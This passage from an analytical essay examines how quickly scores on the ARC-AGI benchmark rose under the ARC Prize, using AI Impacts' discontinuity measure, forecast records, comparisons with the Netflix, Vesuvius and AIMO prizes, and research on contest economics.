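AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated in 2020, offers a way to measure jumps. It compares each new record with the one that the earlier trend predicted:

jump in years = (new record − old record) / past gain per year − years elapsed

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in only five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. The first transatlantic telegraph cable produced a jump of 2,085 years in the speed of messages.

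By this measure, the 2024 contest did not produce even a moderate jump. The private-set record had risen by about 3.4 points a year since 2020. At that rate, the contest's 21.2-point gain would have taken 6.2 years. It took five months, so the jump was 5.8 years, or about 4.5 years on the log-odds scale. The gain also came in at least six steps, each a smaller jump.

o3 came closer. Its 87.5% on the semi-private set was 31.5 points above the ARChitects' score, or between nine and ten years of progress at the rate before the prize. Using that slow rate makes the jump look larger, since scores had already sped up by December 2024.

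The method works better for open-ended measures, such as speed, than for test scores. At 3.4 points a year, going from the 34.3% record to a perfect score would take only 19 years, so no ARC result could have counted as a large jump.

AI Impacts studied 38 trends that it had chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that were also clear breaks from the earlier trend. On average, such breaks accounted for 14% of all the progress in a trend, and because of how the group chose its cases, that is probably an overestimate for technology in general. The results differ by type of measure:

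| Type of measure | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as the size of ships | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) |
| Technical feature, such as the intensity of light | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Product's performance at its main purpose, such as cotton ginned per worker | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) |

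Christiano would predict this pattern. Jumps were common in features that were not the main purpose of the work and rarer in measures close to that purpose. But the numbers are small. If product features and product performance were equally prone to jumps, a gap at least this wide in this direction would still arise about one time in twenty. Several trends also come from the same area, such as building heights, so they are not independent.

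Two of the trends concern AI, and neither contains a jump of even ten years' worth of progress. One is the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other is the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, including the 2012 victory of AlexNet, the program usually credited with starting the deep learning boom.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that if running AI on more hardware were a cheap way to improve it, developers would normally have done so already. A sudden jump in ability would require the opportunity to appear suddenly. Something like that happened with o3, because reasoning models gave developers a new way to turn extra computing into higher scores. But cheap improvements can also go unused when few people are looking for them. The small networks that researchers trained on ARC suggest this, since the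 hardware had been available for years.

### What forecasters expected

In a June 2024 post on GPT-4o, Ryan Greenblatt estimated what three top engineers could do if they had a year, $10 million of computing and the ability to retrain the model. He gave them a 70% chance of beating typical paid online workers on ARC and a 35% chance of reaching 85%.

Nobody ran that experiment, but the first forecast now looks cautious. Five months later, the MIT and Cornell groups used a much smaller model and scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set, slightly above the workers' average of about 60%. The second forecast is harder to judge because o3, which passed 85%, is a different and better model.

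An early commenter on *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, a play-money market on Manifold, asked another trader why he expected a score of 85% when the record was about 30%. The trader replied that the tasks seemed easy, that companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and that beating the test brought status. He admitted that his view was mostly a feeling, but his reasons summarize the neglect argument.

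o3 passed 85% on the ARC puzzles in December 2024, about 19 and 14 months before the median forecasts for two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. The median was July 2026 for *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85% on Francois*, with the middle half of the forecast between June 2025 and March 2028. It was February 2026 for *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%*. Only four and six people answered the questions, respectively, so these medians are weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

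The table sets other forecasts beside what happened.

| Source and date | Event | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open, November 2024 | 2024 first-prize winner scores 85% or more | 1% | No, 53.5% |
| Manifold, December 2024 | Grand Prize claimed by end of 2025 | 49% | No |
| Good Judgment Open, November 2025 | 2025 first-prize winner scores 20 to 30% | 54% | Yes, 24% |
| Manifold, October 2025 | Top ARC-AGI-2 score of at least 50% in 2025 | 6% | 54% in December, with Poetiq's software |
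| Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, June 2026 | 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before January 2027 | 52% | Yes, 62.7% in September |

Forecasters did reasonably well when they could watch a contest leaderboard, though the 2024 crowd wrongly assumed that the leading team would win the first prize. They did worse on commercial models, where no leaderboard shows the next scores in advance. In May, traders in Manifold's market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* gave a 16% chance that a model would match the human baseline that year, and one commenter put the chance below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with one test setup, though only 62.7% with the standard one.

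Cost limits affected how some prediction markets resolved. Greenblatt's Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, limited each run to roughly $10,000. o3 scored 91.5% on that set, but the run cost far more than the limit, so the market's option for the end of 2024 resolved "no". At the cheaper setting, o3 scored 82.8%, just short of 85%. A forecast of how soon AI will be able to do something can therefore be right or wrong depending on the cost it assumes.

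### Three other prizes

The Netflix Prize, the Vesuvius Challenge and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) progress prizes also offered about $1 million or more for a measurable result. Netflix wanted better predictions of how its customers would rate films. The Vesuvius Challenge, on which Knoop's team modelled ARC Prize, rewarded people for reading carbonised Roman scrolls from X-ray scans. The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AIMO prizes for open AI models that solve competition mathematics.

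| Prize | Money offered | Time | Teams | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix Prize | $1 million | 34 months, 2006–09 | More than 5,000 with a valid entry | 10% lower error than Netflix's own system |
| Vesuvius Challenge, first grand prize | Over $1 million | About 9 months, 2023 | Over 1,000 in a related Kaggle contest | From no readable passages to more than 2,000 characters |
| AIMO, first progress prize | About $1 million | 3 months, 2024 | About 1,160 | From 3 to 29 problems out of 50 |
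| ARC Prize 2024 | Over $1 million | 5 months, 2024 | 1,430 | From 34.3% to 55.5% |

ARC's gain was the smallest of the three efforts that lasted less than a year. Both ARC and the first AIMO contest ended short of a fixed target. The best AIMO entry solved 29 problems, and the overall prize required 47. Comparing the gains is partly unfair to ARC because the AIMO figure starts from a general model that nobody had adapted to the contest, while ARC's starting score of 34.3% was already the work of specialists. ARC's gain would have looked just as dramatic if it had been measured from GPT-4o's 5%.

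The Netflix contest shows how progress can slow near a target. Its best team had cut the error by 8.4% after a year, but the last 1.6 points took almost two more years and a merger of rival teams. ARC's five-month contest ended too soon to show whether its scores would level off similarly.

The Vesuvius Challenge gave small prizes during the contest to people who published useful discoveries. One contestant noticed a crackle-like texture that marked ink in the scans, and another trained a program on it and found the first word. ARC teams did not have to publish anything until entries had closed.

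The ARC Prize was typical in that it attracted many teams but only a few mattered. An outside company then overtook the contestants, and something similar had happened with the first AIMO contest. Weeks after that contest closed, Google DeepMind announced a system that performed at silver-medal standard on olympiad problems. ARC was more unusual in that scores had stagnated for a long time before the prize and a top team turned down the money.

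### What economists have found about prizes

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas, examines the prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered for farm inventions from 1839 to 1939. The Society rotated many of the prize categories on a fixed schedule. Because the schedule did not depend on which technologies were already advancing, the researchers could separate the effect of a prize from ordinary progress. The prizes drew many more entries and improved the quality of patents at the time, and medals had a larger effect than money.

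That fits ARC, where Greenblatt and Jeremy Berman worked for a leaderboard that paid nothing. A standard economic model of contests gives another reason to doubt that cash was the main motive. If each team's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort, and all *n* teams are alike, each will spend

*V*(*n* − 1) / *n*²

on a prize worth *V*. ARC Prize 2024 offered about $125,000 to its best programs and papers if nobody reached 85%. Split among 1,430 equal teams, that would justify about $87 of effort each. With six serious teams it would justify about $17,400 each, still not much for months of skilled work. The model leaves out the slim chance of the Grand Prize, but also the reputation, jobs and investment that a good score could bring.

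More entrants do not always produce a better result. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani, 2011) examined 9,661 software contests. More rivals made each contestant try less hard, because the chance of winning fell, but they also raised the chance that someone would find an exceptional solution. The second effect was stronger for problems where nobody knew which approach would work. ARC was such a problem, so broad publicity was probably sensible, even though most of the teams it attracted never came near the record.

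### Which abilities would respond as quickly?

ARC had several features that help effort produce results quickly. Attempts took little time or computing power. A Kaggle run took at most 12 hours on an old processor, and Greenblatt needed only about six days to reach 50% on public tasks. A researcher could find out within a day that an idea was bad and try another.

Software could also score every attempt at a puzzle, including partly correct ones. In *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, Berman describes how his system first counted the worked examples that a candidate program reproduced perfectly, then counted the correct cells in the remaining examples. This partial credit let the system identify nearly correct programs and improve them, which the official all-or-nothing score would not have allowed.

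MindsAI had already built a strong method that few people knew about, so the first gains after the launch needed little new research. Other entrants built on language models that were improving for reasons unrelated to the puzzles.

Some practical abilities share the first two features, and many do not. The ratings here are rough judgements.

| Ability | Cheap attempts | Automatic scoring |
|---|---|---|
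| Writing software that passes given tests | Yes | Yes |
| Proving theorems in a formal language | Yes | Yes |
| Finding security flaws in a simulated network | Yes | Mostly |
| Judging whether an image suits a business | Yes | No, people must judge |
| Doing housework with a robot | No | Partly |
| Developing a medicine | No | No, trials take years |

The other two features also matter, but unused work is hard for outsiders to see. In early 2024, few people could have known that MindsAI's method had so much room for improvement. A forecaster can at least ask whether most attempts have used one approach, as they had on ARC in 2020, and whether methods that worked in nearby fields have not been tried.

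Better base models can close a gap even without easy scoring or focused effort. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Mike Knoop for The Cognitive Revolution, had struggled at his company, Waymark, to get AI to judge how good an image looked. Progress on the public test for that skill had also been slow. Then general models that could read images largely solved the problem, and Waymark could ask one whether a picture suited a particular business.

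For abilities in the upper rows of the table, slow progress in the past is therefore weak evidence that future progress will be slow, particularly if few people have worked on them. Robots and medicines may still improve quickly, but extra researchers cannot shorten every experiment, and a million-dollar prize would buy far fewer attempts.

### When scores rise without the ability

A test score can also improve because people have become better at the test. In the same interview, Knoop pointed to programs that beat people at poker, Go and chess. Researchers needed new search methods and new training data for each game, whereas a person can learn a new card game in a few hours. On this view, focused effort closes one gap at a time without improving the general ability to learn. The 2024 winner's drop in score on ARC-AGI-2 supports this view, as does a similar drop for the released o3, which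 *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* reports.

A real improvement may also have little use outside the test. Netflix never fully deployed the system that won its prize, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. An ARC solver that works only on coloured grids has even less practical value, although its methods may be useful elsewhere.

The objection is weaker for general models, which later solved the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles too. The time this took is a rough measure of how far ability lagged behind the scores. The best contest program passed 55% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2024, and a system first reached a similar score on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, 13 months later. o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and Gemini 3 Deep Think came within half a point of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 in February 2026, 14 months later. A forecaster who took either ARC-AGI-1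 score as proof that AI could handle unfamiliar puzzles of this kind would have been about a year too early.
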